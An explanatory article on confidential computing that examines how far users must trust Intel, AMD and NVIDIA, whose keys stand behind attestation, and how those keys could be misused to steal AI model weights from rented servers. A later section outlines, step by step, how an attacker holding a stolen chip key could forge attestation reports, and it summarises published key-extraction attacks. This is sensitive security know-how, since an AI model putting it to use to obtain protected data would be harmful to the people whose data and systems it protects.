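# Chipmakers as single points of trust in confidential computing

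## What does a user of confidential computing have to trust?

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it. The processor runs the work in an isolated region of memory that the machine's operator should not be able to read, and it signs a report that a remote customer can use to check that the isolation is in place. A firm or public body can then rent a server without having to trust its operator. Gematik, a German certification body for digital health services, requires the technique for electronic patient records, according to *SoK*, a survey of cloud offerings (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025).

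The customer has to trust the chipmaker, or hardware vendor, instead of the cloud provider. The chipmaker designs the processor, issues its identity certificates and signs its firmware, the low-level code that runs the chip. In cloud data centres, the main chipmakers are Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, all American.

### Why the protection sits in hardware

Encryption has long covered data at rest on a disk and data in transit across a network. Data in use, which sits in memory while a processor works on it, is harder to protect because ordinary processors compute on unencrypted values. On an ordinary rented server, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into virtual machines for different customers) can read the memory of all those virtual machines.

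Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Confidential computing* (2025), judges current methods too inefficient for general use. In the meantime, the industry has turned to hardware. The Confidential Computing Consortium argues in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) that protection belongs in the lowest layer, the silicon, because an attacker who controls one layer of a computer can get around the security of every layer above it. This also means that no lower layer can check the silicon. Engineers call such a component a root of trust, meaning that every later check relies on it working correctly and cannot test whether it does.

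### How it works

The isolated region is a trusted execution environment (TEE). The Consortium requires a TEE to prevent outsiders from reading or altering the data inside it and from altering the code. These outsiders include the host's operating system, its administrators and the owner of the building.

Confidential computing protects data largely by encrypting memory. In AMD's design (AMD 2020), each protected virtual machine has its own encryption key. A hardware random number generator produces the key, and the processor holds it in registers that software cannot read, so a hypervisor that reads the machine's memory gets only ciphertext. Encryption alone would not stop a hostile hypervisor from replacing a page of memory with an older copy, which it could do without decrypting either one. AMD prevents this with a table that records the owner of each page, and the processor blocks writes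 by anything else. Intel adds a short cryptographic checksum to each line of memory, and a failed check shuts the virtual machine down.

Secrecy is of little use if the wrong program is running inside. The hardware therefore takes a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of what the host loaded at the start. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, gives the rule in slightly simplified form. For each page of memory loaded, the firmware computes

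new digest = Hash(old digest ‖ page ‖ page metadata)

where ‖ means joining the data end to end. Changing a single bit of any page, or the order of the pages, gives a different final digest.

Remote attestation sends that fingerprint to the customer. A verifier, which may be the customer or a service acting for her, sends the hardware a random challenge. The hardware puts the challenge, the measurement and its firmware version numbers into a report and signs it with the chip's attestation key. The verifier checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends with the chipmaker, then compares the measurement with the expected value. The challenge proves that the report is fresh. Whoever acts on the result, for example by handing over a password, is called the relying party.

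Products differ in how much they put inside the TEE. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolate a single application or part of one. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, so customers do not have to rewrite their programs. Arm, a British firm that licenses processor designs to other manufacturers, has a comparable scheme, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which protects virtual machines called Realms (Arm, 2023). With its Hopper generation, NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. That mode needs a confidential virtual machine on the main processor to work, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a reconstruction of how NVIDIA's largely closed system operates.

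### Secret weights on a rented server

Suppose a developer has trained an AI model and wants to run it in a data centre she does not own. She needs to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, because anyone who copies them has the model. She rents a server with an Intel or AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU, both in confidential mode.

1. She encrypts the weights at home, uploads the ciphertext and keeps the decryption key.
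2. The provider's hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine with her software in it, and the processor measures what it loads.
3. Inside that machine, NVIDIA's driver agrees on session keys with the GPU and fetches the GPU's own attestation report.
4. Her software generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. It asks the processor for a report that includes a hash of the public key along with her challenge.
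5. She checks both reports: the signatures, the firmware versions, the measurement.
6. If everything passes, she encrypts the decryption key so that only the holder of the new private key can open it, and sends it. The virtual machine unlocks the weights and passes them to the GPU.

Without the hash in the fourth step, she would know that a genuine confidential machine exists somewhere, but not whether she was talking to it.

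The weights travel to the GPU over a connection that the provider could tap, so the virtual machine encrypts them again and places them in a shared area of memory called a "bounce buffer". The GPU collects them from there and decrypts them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this arrangement and a faster alternative for newer hardware, which encrypts the link directly. The weights then sit unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, because the GPU has to compute on them. They are protected there by the GPU's access controls and by the physical difficulty of probing memory sealed into the same package as the chip.

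| Party | On an ordinary rented server | With both chips in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud staff | Can read the weights | Cannot, short of a serious physical attack |
| Hypervisor and host system | Can read the weights | Cannot, but can stop the machine |
| Other tenants | The hypervisor keeps them out | The hardware keeps them out |
| Maker of the main processor | Trusted | Trusted |
| NVIDIA | Trusted | Trusted |
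| Foundry that manufactures the chips | Trusted | Trusted |
| The developer's own software | Trusted | Trusted |

In this table, a "trusted" party is one that could defeat the protection, whether or not anyone has reason to consider it trustworthy. All the hardware, firmware and software that could do so make up the trusted computing base (TCB), which confidential computing aims to shrink.

The top rows are somewhat optimistic. A valid signature on its own proves only that the chip is genuine and its firmware current. In *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg describe a series of further checks, from the virtual machine's firmware through its kernel (the core of the operating system) to the applications. They found that customers of the clouds they studied could complete many of these checks only partly. Eisoldt and colleagues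 went further, concluding that every major provider keeps control of critical parts of the trusted software. A customer who accepts the provider's own components, or its word that attestation passed, is trusting the provider again. In principle, providers could fix this by publishing their components and letting customers check them.

Users have to trust the chipmakers with or without confidential computing, because a hidden flaw in a processor would compromise an ordinary server too. In that sense, confidential computing adds no one new to trust. But the NCSC calls the trustworthiness of the TEE vendor a new dependency, and it is one for the developer, who would not have sent her weights to this data centre without the chipmakers' signatures. She now relies on those signatures where she would previously have relied on a contract with the provider or a locked room of her own.

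### The manufacturer that every threat model assumes

A threat model states which attackers a product should withstand, and the chipmakers are open about the limits of theirs. AMD treats its chip as "fully trusted", including the Secure Processor, a small security coprocessor that runs AMD's firmware. It assumes that the hypervisor, the device drivers and the other virtual machines are malicious and may be conspiring. Intel likewise trusts its processor hardware, its signed code modules and the software that signs attestations. Arm (2021) notes that its guarantees "assume a correct implementation". In the Linux kernel's documentation, Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* treats the host as a possible attacker but assumes that the hardware protections are "available and intact".

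NVIDIA's paper comes closest to addressing this question. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a server's operator has, at start-up, implicitly trusted the hardware vendors to have done "the right thing", and they offer attestation as the way to confirm it. But NVIDIA itself burns the key that identifies the GPU into the chip during manufacturing, so attestation can reveal a counterfeit card or outdated firmware but can't show whether NVIDIA did the right thing. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) makes the general point that attestation alone cannot guarantee the absence of vulnerabilities or backdoors.

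The Consortium's common threat model places attacks during chip manufacture, and attacks while a chip's keys are being generated or injected, outside the scope of confidential computing. Only "gross" changes, such as an added debugging port, are in scope. According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), designers are unlikely to extend the model to cover tampering in the manufacturer's supply chain, because that would require new TEE designs.

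Researchers told AMD that an attacker with administrator rights and physical access to the motherboard might be able to compromise SEV-SNP machines. AMD replied in its bulletin, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, that it planned no mitigation because the attack fell outside the published threat model. Customers worried about an out-of-scope attacker should not expect the product to become more secure against one. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, therefore tells users with highly sensitive data to weigh the whole supply chain.

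### How a single point of trust can fail

A single point of trust is a party whose failure alone defeats the protection, because every check the user can make assumes that party behaves well. The developer in the example has at least two, the makers of the main processor and the GPU. Anyone who subverts the main processor gets the weights before they reach the GPU, and anyone who subverts the GPU gets them afterwards. If each chipmaker had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of failing her, her total risk would be nearly two in a hundred. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin systems pair its GPUs with its own Vera processor, which also has confidential computing features, as CRN Asia reports in *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. One chipmaker can then be responsible for the whole machine, so the user has one fewer party to trust but depends more on NVIDIA.

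A chipmaker can fail its users in four ways. A government might compel it to sign altered firmware or certify a false identity. A thief might copy its keys and do the same without its knowledge. Somebody inside the company or at the foundry might deliberately build in a hidden weakness. Or the engineers might make a mistake. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, covers the first three in a draft threat model, which lists a "compromised, coerced, or adversarial" attestation service among the attackers to plan for. Such a service could issue valid-looking signed answers for the wrong machine.

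Of these failures, only honest error has a routine remedy. Google's review of Intel TDX 1.5 found several vulnerabilities in the TDX module, the Intel-signed software that manages the protected machines, including a way to leak the module's confidential memory. When a chipmaker learns of such a flaw, it can issue new firmware with a higher version number, and the developer can refuse to release her key to anything older. The Consortium calls this process TCB recovery. It works only if an unchangeable part of the chip is still sound and the chipmaker wants its users to know about the flaw. A chipmaker acting under compulsion or with hidden malice does not want them to know, and no chipmaker can announce a theft that nobody has noticed. In all three cases, the developer could see correct signatures and current version numbers and send her key.

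The NCSC considers one case, a cloud provider colluding with a hardware supplier, and thinks it possible in theory but extremely hard to carry out, let alone keep secret. That seems right for a voluntary conspiracy between two companies with reputations to lose. Other attackers face a real obstacle too, since the chipmaker does not run the server, and somebody misusing its keys would usually also need access to the machine or its network traffic. The argument applies much less to a state that can give orders to both companies, or to a thief who already works at the data centre.

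Refusal of service is a different kind of concern because it exposes nothing. None of these products guarantees that a protected machine will keep running, since the host can always cut its processor time or power, as AMD and Intel both say. A customer can move to another host if one refuses service, but a chipmaker is harder to escape. MITRE's draft includes an attestation service that withholds its results. If the developer needs those results to release the key, her weights stay secret but are unusable in every data centre that relies on the service.

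## Whose keys stand behind an attestation?

When the developer checks the reports from her rented server, she follows the signatures up a chain of certificates to a root certificate, which the chipmaker has signed with its own key. She can do this on a laptop with free software. But only Intel can certify the key in an Intel processor, and the same holds for AMD and NVIDIA, so she still relies on the chipmaker's root key even when she runs the check herself.

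The chipmaker may also know the private key of the chip it certifies, in which case it can produce signatures that nobody could tell apart from the chip's own. It could avoid knowing the key by letting each chip create its own and collecting only the public half to certify. It could still fake a chip by certifying a key of its own, but the false certificate would contain a different public key from the real one, and somebody who compared the two might notice.

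Chipmakers rarely state outright which arrangement they use, but the mathematics narrows it down. The chip keys in question belong to a signature scheme called ECDSA. Intel and AMD processors compute them roughly like this:

d = KDF(fused secret, firmware version)

Q = d × G

The fused secret is a random number that the manufacturer burns permanently into the chip. KDF is a key derivation function, which irreversibly mixes its inputs. The result, d, is the private key. Multiplying a fixed public point G on an elliptic curve by d gives the public key Q, and nobody can feasibly work back from Q to d. But anyone computing Q from the fused secret must compute d first. So if a chipmaker can produce a chip's public key without receiving it from the chip, it can also produce the private key, unless it stored a list of public keys at the factory.

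### Intel

Intel burns two secret keys into each processor. The root provisioning key identifies the chip to Intel, and the root seal key protects data that programs store on that machine. Intel says it removes all traces of the root seal key from its systems once the key is in the chip.

Intel seems to treat the provisioning key differently. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test of Intel and NVIDIA attestation on Google's cloud by the security firm CENSUS, reports that Intel keeps a copy in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports the same, citing older SGX documentation, and adds that Intel no longer publishes documentation about this key.

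A signed report takes four steps:

1. The processor derives a provisioning certification key (PCK) from its secret and from the version numbers of its security-critical code. That code includes the microcode, which defines how the processor carries out its instructions and which Intel can update after sale.
2. A small Intel program, the provisioning certification enclave, holds the PCK inside an SGX region on the same machine.
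3. Another Intel program, the quoting enclave, generates the attestation key, and the provisioning certification enclave signs that key with the PCK.
4. The customer's virtual machine produces a local report, which nobody outside the machine can verify. The quoting enclave signs it with the attestation key, and Intel calls the result a quote.

Intel's root certificate authority signs an intermediate authority's certificate, and that authority signs the PCK certificate. Intel (2020) specifies ECDSA on the P-256 curve, with the SHA-256 hash function, for the whole chain. The root certificate is valid until the end of 2049, and a PCK certificate is valid for about seven years. TDX uses the same root as the older SGX.

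Intel can almost certainly compute a chip's PCK for servers with a single processor. A customer who sends the chip's encrypted identifier and version numbers gets a PCK certificate back, without having to register the chip first. Intel must therefore have another source for the public key, and a stored root provisioning key would supply it. heise online describes the PCK as coming from both root keys, which would prevent Intel from computing it. But according to Intel's own glossary, provisioning keys depend on a single platform key, and only the keys that seal stored data mix in a further value.

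AI servers usually have two processors, and for these servers Intel states whether it keeps the keys. When the server first starts, the microcode generates a random platform key for the processors to share. It encrypts this key for Intel's registration service, which uses it to compute the PCK's public half. According to Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components*, the server's owner can choose direct registration, in which Intel stores the platform keys, or indirect registration, in which Intel discards them after issuing the certificate. A "Cached Keys" flag in the certificate records the choice, which the owner can change only by resetting the server and generating new keys.

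The developer can therefore see from the certificate whether Intel keeps the secret behind her server's signature. But the cloud provider chooses whether Intel keeps it, and she has to trust Intel when it says it has deleted the secret.

Deleting the root seal key gives limited protection. According to CENSUS, the quoting enclave derives its attestation key from the root seal key, so Intel should be unable to reproduce that attestation key. But Intel doesn't need it, because anyone who holds the PCK's private half can certify a new attestation key and the certificate chain will still verify. CENSUS also makes this point, but it wrongly adds that only Intel can access the private half. Intel's documents show that an enclave on the chip has it too.

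Intel once played a larger part in each check. In its original scheme, customers relied on the free Intel Attestation Service to validate quotes. Chips signed with EPID, which let a chip prove it was genuine without identifying itself. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) presents the alternative, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). Large companies had asked to build their own attestation services. Intel explains that some did not want to outsource decisions about trust, and that peer-to-peer networks did not want a single point of verification.

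DCAP uses ordinary ECDSA certificates that customers can download, store and check themselves, and Intel has since retired the older service. Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* notes that third parties can write and sign their own quoting enclaves under DCAP. The PCK still has to certify the enclave's attestation key.

### AMD

AMD's chain starts with the AMD Root Key (ARK), which signs the AMD SEV Key (ASK), which signs a certificate for the individual chip. Each processor generation has its own root, although a minor product line can use another's. The ARK and ASK are 4,096-bit RSA keys and sign using RSA-PSS with SHA-384. AMD keeps the ARK in hardware security modules (HSMs).

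An AMD chip's own key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), an ECDSA key on the P-384 curve. It signs attestation reports directly, without an intermediary like Intel's quoting enclave. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) reconstructs how the key is derived by examining AMD's firmware. The chip takes a 48-byte secret from its fuses, modifies it according to the firmware versions and turns the result into a key pair.

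The version matters because of how the modification works. For a single firmware component, in simplified form:

secret for version v = the fused secret, hashed N − v times

Here N is the highest possible version number. Firmware at version 7 can hash its value once to get the value for version 6, but it would have to reverse the hash to get the value for version 8. Old firmware with a known vulnerability therefore can't sign as though it were up to date. AMD's earlier design used the same key for all versions, so an attacker who extracted it through old firmware could claim to be running any version.

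AMD does not say outright that it keeps the fused secrets, but its documentation suggests that it does. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) explains that the company's Key Distribution System (KDS) generates each certificate when someone requests it. Customers can prepare for an update by requesting certificates for firmware versions that AMD has not yet released, yet no chip can have sent AMD a public key for firmware it has never run.

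AMD probably re-derives each key from a stored secret, which is a much simpler explanation than a list of public keys from the factory. A request for AMD's Milan processors includes four version numbers, three of which can take 128 values and one 256, so a complete list would have about 537 million entries for every chip. AMD could use a shorter list, since it rejects version numbers above a current maximum. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) treats it as a general fact about these products that the vendor knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it.

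AMD also offers cloud providers a different signing key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), and AMD clearly holds the secret behind this one. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a 256-bit seed for each combination of cloud provider and processor generation. The provider requests certificates and the hashed secrets from AMD's KDS, then loads the key into its machines. The ARK signs a second intermediate key, the ASVK, which signs the VLEK certificates.

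A virtual machine can request a report under either key, as *SNPGuard* (2024) explains. A VCEK certificate includes the chip's hardware identifier, while a VLEK certificate includes the cloud provider's identifier. With a VLEK, the developer learns which company's fleet her server belongs to, but all that provider's chips of the same generation and firmware version share the key.

### NVIDIA and Arm

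NVIDIA publishes less about its keys. It certifies the identity key burned into each GPU, and the GPU signs its reports with ECDSA on the P-384 curve. In Intel's (2026) sample attestation result for two Blackwell GPUs, the certificate chain behind the GPU's report is valid until the end of the year 9999, so in practice it never expires. Separate NVIDIA certificates for the expected measurements of the driver and the video BIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware) expire in late 2027.

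Three online services stand behind the GPU's report, which NVIDIA (2026) defines in its licence terms:

- The Reference Integrity Manifest service (RIM) publishes the known-good states of firmware, drivers and other software.
- The Online Certificate Status Protocol service (OCSP) answers whether a certificate is valid, revoked or unknown.
- The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) receives a GPU's evidence, compares it with the reference values and returns a signed pass or fail.

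It is unclear whether NVIDIA keeps a copy of each GPU's private key. The terms list a "device unique identity key pair" among the data that NVIDIA may collect, which taken literally includes the private key. The lawyers probably meant only the public key, because a GPU that released its private key to software would be useless for attestation. But NVIDIA put the key into the chip, so a cautious user would assume that it could have kept a copy.

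Arm differs because other companies make the chips. Those manufacturers, rather than Arm, would have to create and certify the key that a CCA machine uses to sign its "platform token", and each could make its own choice about keeping secrets. Sakurai found no production CCA hardware available in 2026 and had to test with an emulator, so there is little practice to compare yet.

| Chip key | Type | Who else can have the private half? |
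|---|---|---|
| Intel PCK, single processor | ECDSA P-256 | Intel, almost certainly |
| Intel PCK, several processors, direct registration | ECDSA P-256 | Intel, which stores the secret behind it |
| Intel PCK, several processors, indirect registration | ECDSA P-256 | Intel briefly, until it discards the secret |
| AMD VCEK | ECDSA P-384 | AMD, almost certainly |
| AMD VLEK | ECDSA P-384 | AMD |
| NVIDIA identity key | ECDSA P-384 | Not disclosed |

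### Checking the rented server

Suppose the developer's server has two Intel processors and one NVIDIA GPU. She begins with a copy of Intel's root certificate, which she downloaded and built into her software. No later step checks whether she was right to trust it.

She uses the root's public key to verify the intermediate authority's certificate, and the intermediate authority's key to verify the PCK certificate. She uses the PCK to verify the attestation key, and the attestation key to verify the quote. She then checks Intel's revocation lists to see whether Intel has withdrawn any of the certificates, and compares the version numbers with Intel's published list of current versions. Intel signs that list with a separate key, whose certificate leads to the same root.

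The remaining checks on the quote, of the measurement, the challenge and the hash of the public key, are her own.

A verifier checks the GPU's report in a similar way. It uses NVIDIA's certificates to authenticate the key that signed the report, NVIDIA's manifests to get the expected measurements, and NVIDIA's OCSP service to confirm that the certificates have not been revoked.

| What she needs to know | Whose signature or value settles it |
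|---|---|
| The processors are genuine | Intel |
| Their firmware has no known serious hole | Intel |
| Nobody has revoked their certificates | Intel |
| The virtual machine is running her software | Her own reference value |
| She is talking to that virtual machine | Her own challenge and the key hash |
| The GPU is genuine | NVIDIA |
| Its firmware and driver are known-good versions | NVIDIA |
| Nobody has revoked its certificates | NVIDIA |

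On an AMD server, AMD would take Intel's place in the first three rows.

CENSUS got nearly this procedure to work in April 2025, on early-access Google machines with Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Its test server generated a key pair and a certificate and put the certificate's hash into the Intel quote. The client checked the quote against Intel's root, then fetched the GPU's result over a connection that used the same certificate.

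But CENSUS also found that the GPU's report does not cover the driver itself, though it does cover the firmware that the driver loads. A tampered driver could interfere with the encrypted session between the virtual machine and the GPU. The developer has to include the driver in what the main processor measures, so her confidence in the NVIDIA chain depends partly on the Intel one.

A user also cannot always produce her own reference values. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source code and got the same fingerprint as Intel's signed version. At the time, it could not do this for the TDX module, so a user had to accept Intel's value for that component.

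### What a user can do alone

The developer can verify every signature herself, write her own verifier and decide which measurements to accept. She can be stricter than the chipmaker, for instance by refusing firmware that Intel still considers current or keeping her own list of banned chips. Intel publishes its DCAP tools as open source, and *SNPGuard* shows how to verify AMD reports with open-source software.

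She can also store most of what she needs in advance. Intel supplies a reference caching server for use inside a data centre. AMD's certificates last seven years. *AMD Key Distribution Service*, a short guide on the wiki of the IETF, the internet standards body, describes the KDS as a global service that returns a chip's certificate to a caller who knows the product name and hardware identifier. NVIDIA's Trust Outpost software caches reference values and revocation data. With these in place, her verifier could run for a while without connecting to any chipmaker.

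Stored data goes out of date, however. If Intel revokes a chip's certificate on Tuesday and the developer last refreshed her cache on Monday, her verifier will keep accepting the chip until she refreshes again. The less often she contacts the chipmaker, the longer she may trust a chip that the company already knows is insecure.

Only the chipmaker can keep the system current, which requires issuing certificates for new chips and new firmware, revoking certificates, and publishing reference values for closed firmware. After a security update, an Intel or AMD chip has a new key and needs a new certificate before anyone will accept its reports. Customers who fetched AMD certificates in advance can keep operating through an interruption, but only up to the highest firmware version that AMD was willing to certify.

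### Hosted verifiers and their terms

Many customers would rather not run a verifier. Intel Trust Authority, Intel's hosted service, checks a quote for them and returns a signed token with the result. The customer must then trust the service as well as the chip's certificates. CENSUS advises users to check the token's signature and compare its contents with the original quote. Users can also verify the quote directly with data from Intel, which keeps the service out of the trusted computing base.

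For a server with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel Trust Authority checks the processor's quote itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel returns no token at all, so a relying party that waits for the combined result needs both companies' servers to be up.

Intel also offers a local verifier for GPU evidence. It replaces the call to NRAS but still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status. The customer gains some protection against an outage but still relies on NVIDIA to judge which firmware is good.

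Under NVIDIA's terms, last modified on September 4, 2026, development use is free but commercial use requires a paid enterprise licence. The licence covers the attestation software as well as the online services, so a company that avoids NRAS by running NVIDIA's tools locally still needs one. Paying customers get a service-level agreement for the attestation services.

The terms also allow NVIDIA to collect IP addresses, the device certificates that uniquely identify a customer's GPU, and the "identity key pair" discussed above. NVIDIA may use this data to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting, and it promises to delete the data when it no longer needs it for those purposes. An IP address recorded with a device certificate shows roughly where a particular GPU is, which is one reason attestation comes up in proposals for checking the location of exported chips.

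A company that caches NVIDIA's results for its own users must also pass on news of revocations promptly and must not alter results that it presents as NVIDIA's. It must publish how often it caches and warn users that NVIDIA may update its data more often. NVIDIA can audit the company's usage records, normally no more than once a year. The company may not stop its users from going directly to NVIDIA. A developer renting a GPU from a cloud provider could therefore check the provider's account of it, but she would still be relying on NVIDIA.

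### Independent verifiers and independent roots

An independent verifier protects the developer against a hosted service that is down, careless or dishonest. It does not protect her against a false certificate from the chipmaker, because every signature in the chain up to the root would be correct. To guard against that, she would need an independent root, meaning somebody other than the chipmaker who could establish that a key belongs to a genuine chip.

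Intel's design comes close to letting another organisation vouch for Intel processors. A server with several processors can in principle register with an authority other than Intel's if it generates new platform keys. But that authority would still rely on Intel to determine which processors are genuine, because it would check them against a database of certificates that Intel issued for each one.

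Operators can add their own signatures. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for the chip's identifier, so a customer can confirm who has physical control of the machine. The customer's verifier checks the chipmaker's certificate chain first and stops if that check fails, so the operator's signature cannot replace the chipmaker's.

A buyer who owned her servers could go further and record each chip's public key on delivery. She could then recognise the chip without consulting a certificate, and a newly certified fake would not match her records. She would have to record the keys again after every security update, since Intel's and AMD's keys change with the firmware version. Her records would not protect her against a chipmaker that had the chip's private key or could compute it, because its forged reports would match the public key she had recorded.

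## What could someone do with a chipmaker's keys?

To forge an attestation report, an attacker needs a signing key that leads back to the chipmaker's root. Several keys qualify, and losing some would do much more harm than losing others. The holder of the firmware signing key can instead change what a genuine chip does, without changing the certificates. A thief, a chipmaker misusing its own keys or a government compelling the chipmaker could all use the keys in these ways.

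| Key | What the holder can do | Does revocation help? | Could a user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's attestation key, or Intel's PCK | Pose as that chip to any customer who would accept it | Yes, once someone identifies the chip, except for AMD's oldest keys | Only if she expects particular chips |
| Intermediate certificate key | Invent any number of chips in the product lines it covers | Yes, but honest chips need new certificates | Perhaps, by asking the chipmaker for the certificate and comparing |
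| Root key | The same, and also sign false revocations | No, users must remove the root from their own software | Perhaps, in the same way |
| Firmware signing key | Run altered code on any chip that accepts the key, with control of the host | Rarely, on chips already sold | Not from the report |

### From one chip to a whole product line

An attacker who has one chip's key can sign a report that contains any measurement he likes and appears to come from that chip. On an Intel server, the most useful key to steal is the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), because its holder can certify as many new attestation keys as he wants. The attacker can impersonate only that one chip, but he can deceive many customers with it, because a customer normally accepts any genuine chip with current firmware. A key stolen from a server in a garage can therefore deceive a customer whose provider keeps its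 own machines under guard.

Revoking the chip's certificate stops this, but the chipmaker has to know which chip to revoke. The forged report identifies the chip, but the attacker shows it only to his victim, and it looks correct to her. She might catch him if she kept a list of the chips she expected to encounter, or if the same chip appeared in two places at once. Losing AMD's VLEK, a key that a cloud provider's machines share, would be worse. A thief could pose as any of that provider's machines with the same processor generation and firmware version, and revoking the key would disrupt them all.

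The intermediate key signs the certificates of individual chips. Its holder can certify any number of chips that don't exist, or attach their own public key to the identifier of a real one. A suspicious user could request the certificate from the chipmaker and compare public keys, but a verifier that accepts whatever certificate arrives with the report would not detect the forgery. The chipmaker can recover by using its root key to revoke the intermediate certificate, creating a new one and signing every honest chip's certificate again. Customers who had stored the old certificates would have to fetch new ones.

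A thief with the root key can create his own intermediate authorities. He can also revoke the legitimate ones, which would make genuine machines fail their checks. With Intel's root key, he could also certify a false list of current firmware versions. Intel has a single root, so its loss would affect every SGX and TDX server. AMD has separate roots, so the loss of one would mostly affect a single processor generation.

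No higher authority can revoke a chipmaker's root certificate. The chipmaker would have to announce the loss of its key, and every customer would have to delete the old certificate from their software. A verifier that nobody updated could keep accepting forgeries until the certificate expired, and Intel's doesn't expire for more than two decades.

### Altered firmware on a genuine chip

Whoever holds the firmware signing key can write code that copies out a protected machine's memory, and the chip will run it. The chip still signs its reports with its real key and certificate. The measurement in those reports doesn't change, because it covers the customer's virtual machine and not the firmware that manages it. The firmware version number offers no protection either, because whoever signs the firmware chooses the number.

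Every chip that accepts the key is exposed in principle, but the attacker has to load code onto each machine they want to read, which normally requires control of the host. Revoking the key hardly helps. In the AMD processors that *One Glitch to Rule Them All* examines, the first code to run is stored in read-only memory along with hashes of AMD's public keys, so no update can make these chips reject a key they accepted when they left the factory. A remote customer cannot compare the firmware stored on the motherboard with AMD's official version, though someone at the data centre could.

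On AMD's Zen 1 and Zen 2 processors, the first two generations with this technology, the root key behind the chips' certificates also signed their firmware. A thief could have used it to certify chips that don't exist and to sign malicious firmware for real ones. AMD partly separated these roles in Zen 3, where the firmware that manages protected machines has its own signing key. However, the root key still signs the earlier boot stage, which contains the public key used to check that firmware.

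An attacker may not need the key if the chip checks signatures badly. This problem falls under the question of whether outsiders can inspect firmware.

### What a signing key cannot do

These are signing keys, and none of them encrypts anything. The processor randomly generates the keys that protect memory, and the developer's software generates its own key pair each time it starts. Suppose a thief recorded all the developer's traffic last month and obtains Intel's root key today. He has the encrypted weights and the encrypted message that contained their decryption key. He can't open that message without the private key that her software created inside the virtual machine, and a signing key doesn't help him compute it. He also can't use a signing key to log in to her running server or read its memory.

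His chance comes the next time she starts a machine:

1. He arranges to receive her connection. A dishonest provider receives it anyway. An outsider would have to redirect her traffic, for instance by tampering with internet routing or with the server's address records.
2. He runs an ordinary computer with no protection and generates a key pair on it.
3. When her challenge arrives, he writes a report that contains the challenge, the measurement she expects and a hash of his own public key. He signs it with the stolen chip key, or with a key that he has certified himself.
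4. For the GPU, he passes on a real report from a real NVIDIA card somewhere else.
5. Her checks all succeed, so she encrypts the decryption key for his public key and sends it.
6. He decrypts the weights, which the provider already stores in encrypted form. An outsider would also have to copy them.

With the firmware signing key, a dishonest provider could skip the impersonation. It would install altered firmware on her real server, let her real software load the weights, and then read them from memory.

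In either case the attacker needs both the key and a position on the server or the network. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, makes the same argument about a state that orders a chipmaker to disclose keys and a cloud operator to intercept traffic: "Neither alone is sufficient". A thief who has the root key can't harm the developer if her provider is honest and nobody redirects her connection. But confidential computing exists to protect her from a dishonest provider, and such a provider can defeat that protection with a single stolen chip key.

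### The keys that researchers took from AMD

Academic researchers have extracted attestation keys from both AMD and Intel chips. They did not obtain a root or intermediate key, but their results show what a customer would and would not see if someone did.

In 2021, Robert Buhren and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin used about $42 of equipment to extract endorsement keys from AMD server processors. Their attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, every generation that then supported AMD's protected virtual machines. As proof, they signed the title of their paper with the extracted keys and published the signatures. Anyone could verify the signatures using public keys from AMD's servers.

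AMD cannot revoke the endorsement key on the older chips. The newer VCEK limits the damage when somebody steals a key through a flaw in old firmware, but the Berlin team obtained the secret for the highest possible version number. They could use it to compute a valid key for every version of the chip's firmware, including versions AMD had not yet written.

The same team also showed what someone could do with a stolen firmware signing key. On a Zen 2 machine, they got the security coprocessor to accept firmware signed with their own key, and used it to override the policy that stops a host from decrypting a protected virtual machine's memory. The virtual machine's measurement stayed the same, so a customer's attestation check would still have succeeded.

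The firmware attack required physical access to the server that held the data. The reports could be forged with any chip that supported the technology, including one the attacker had bought. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* concludes that users must consider attestation broken on all three generations.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

On September 30, 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack that extracted a signing key from an Intel SGX server with older DDR4 memory. It required physical access and, as SecurityWeek reported, less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. The extraction took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, and the forged quotes passed Intel's own DCAP verification library. The researchers demonstrated the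 attack against four blockchain networks. Secret Network's test system admitted their machine based on a forged report and sent it the network's secret seed.

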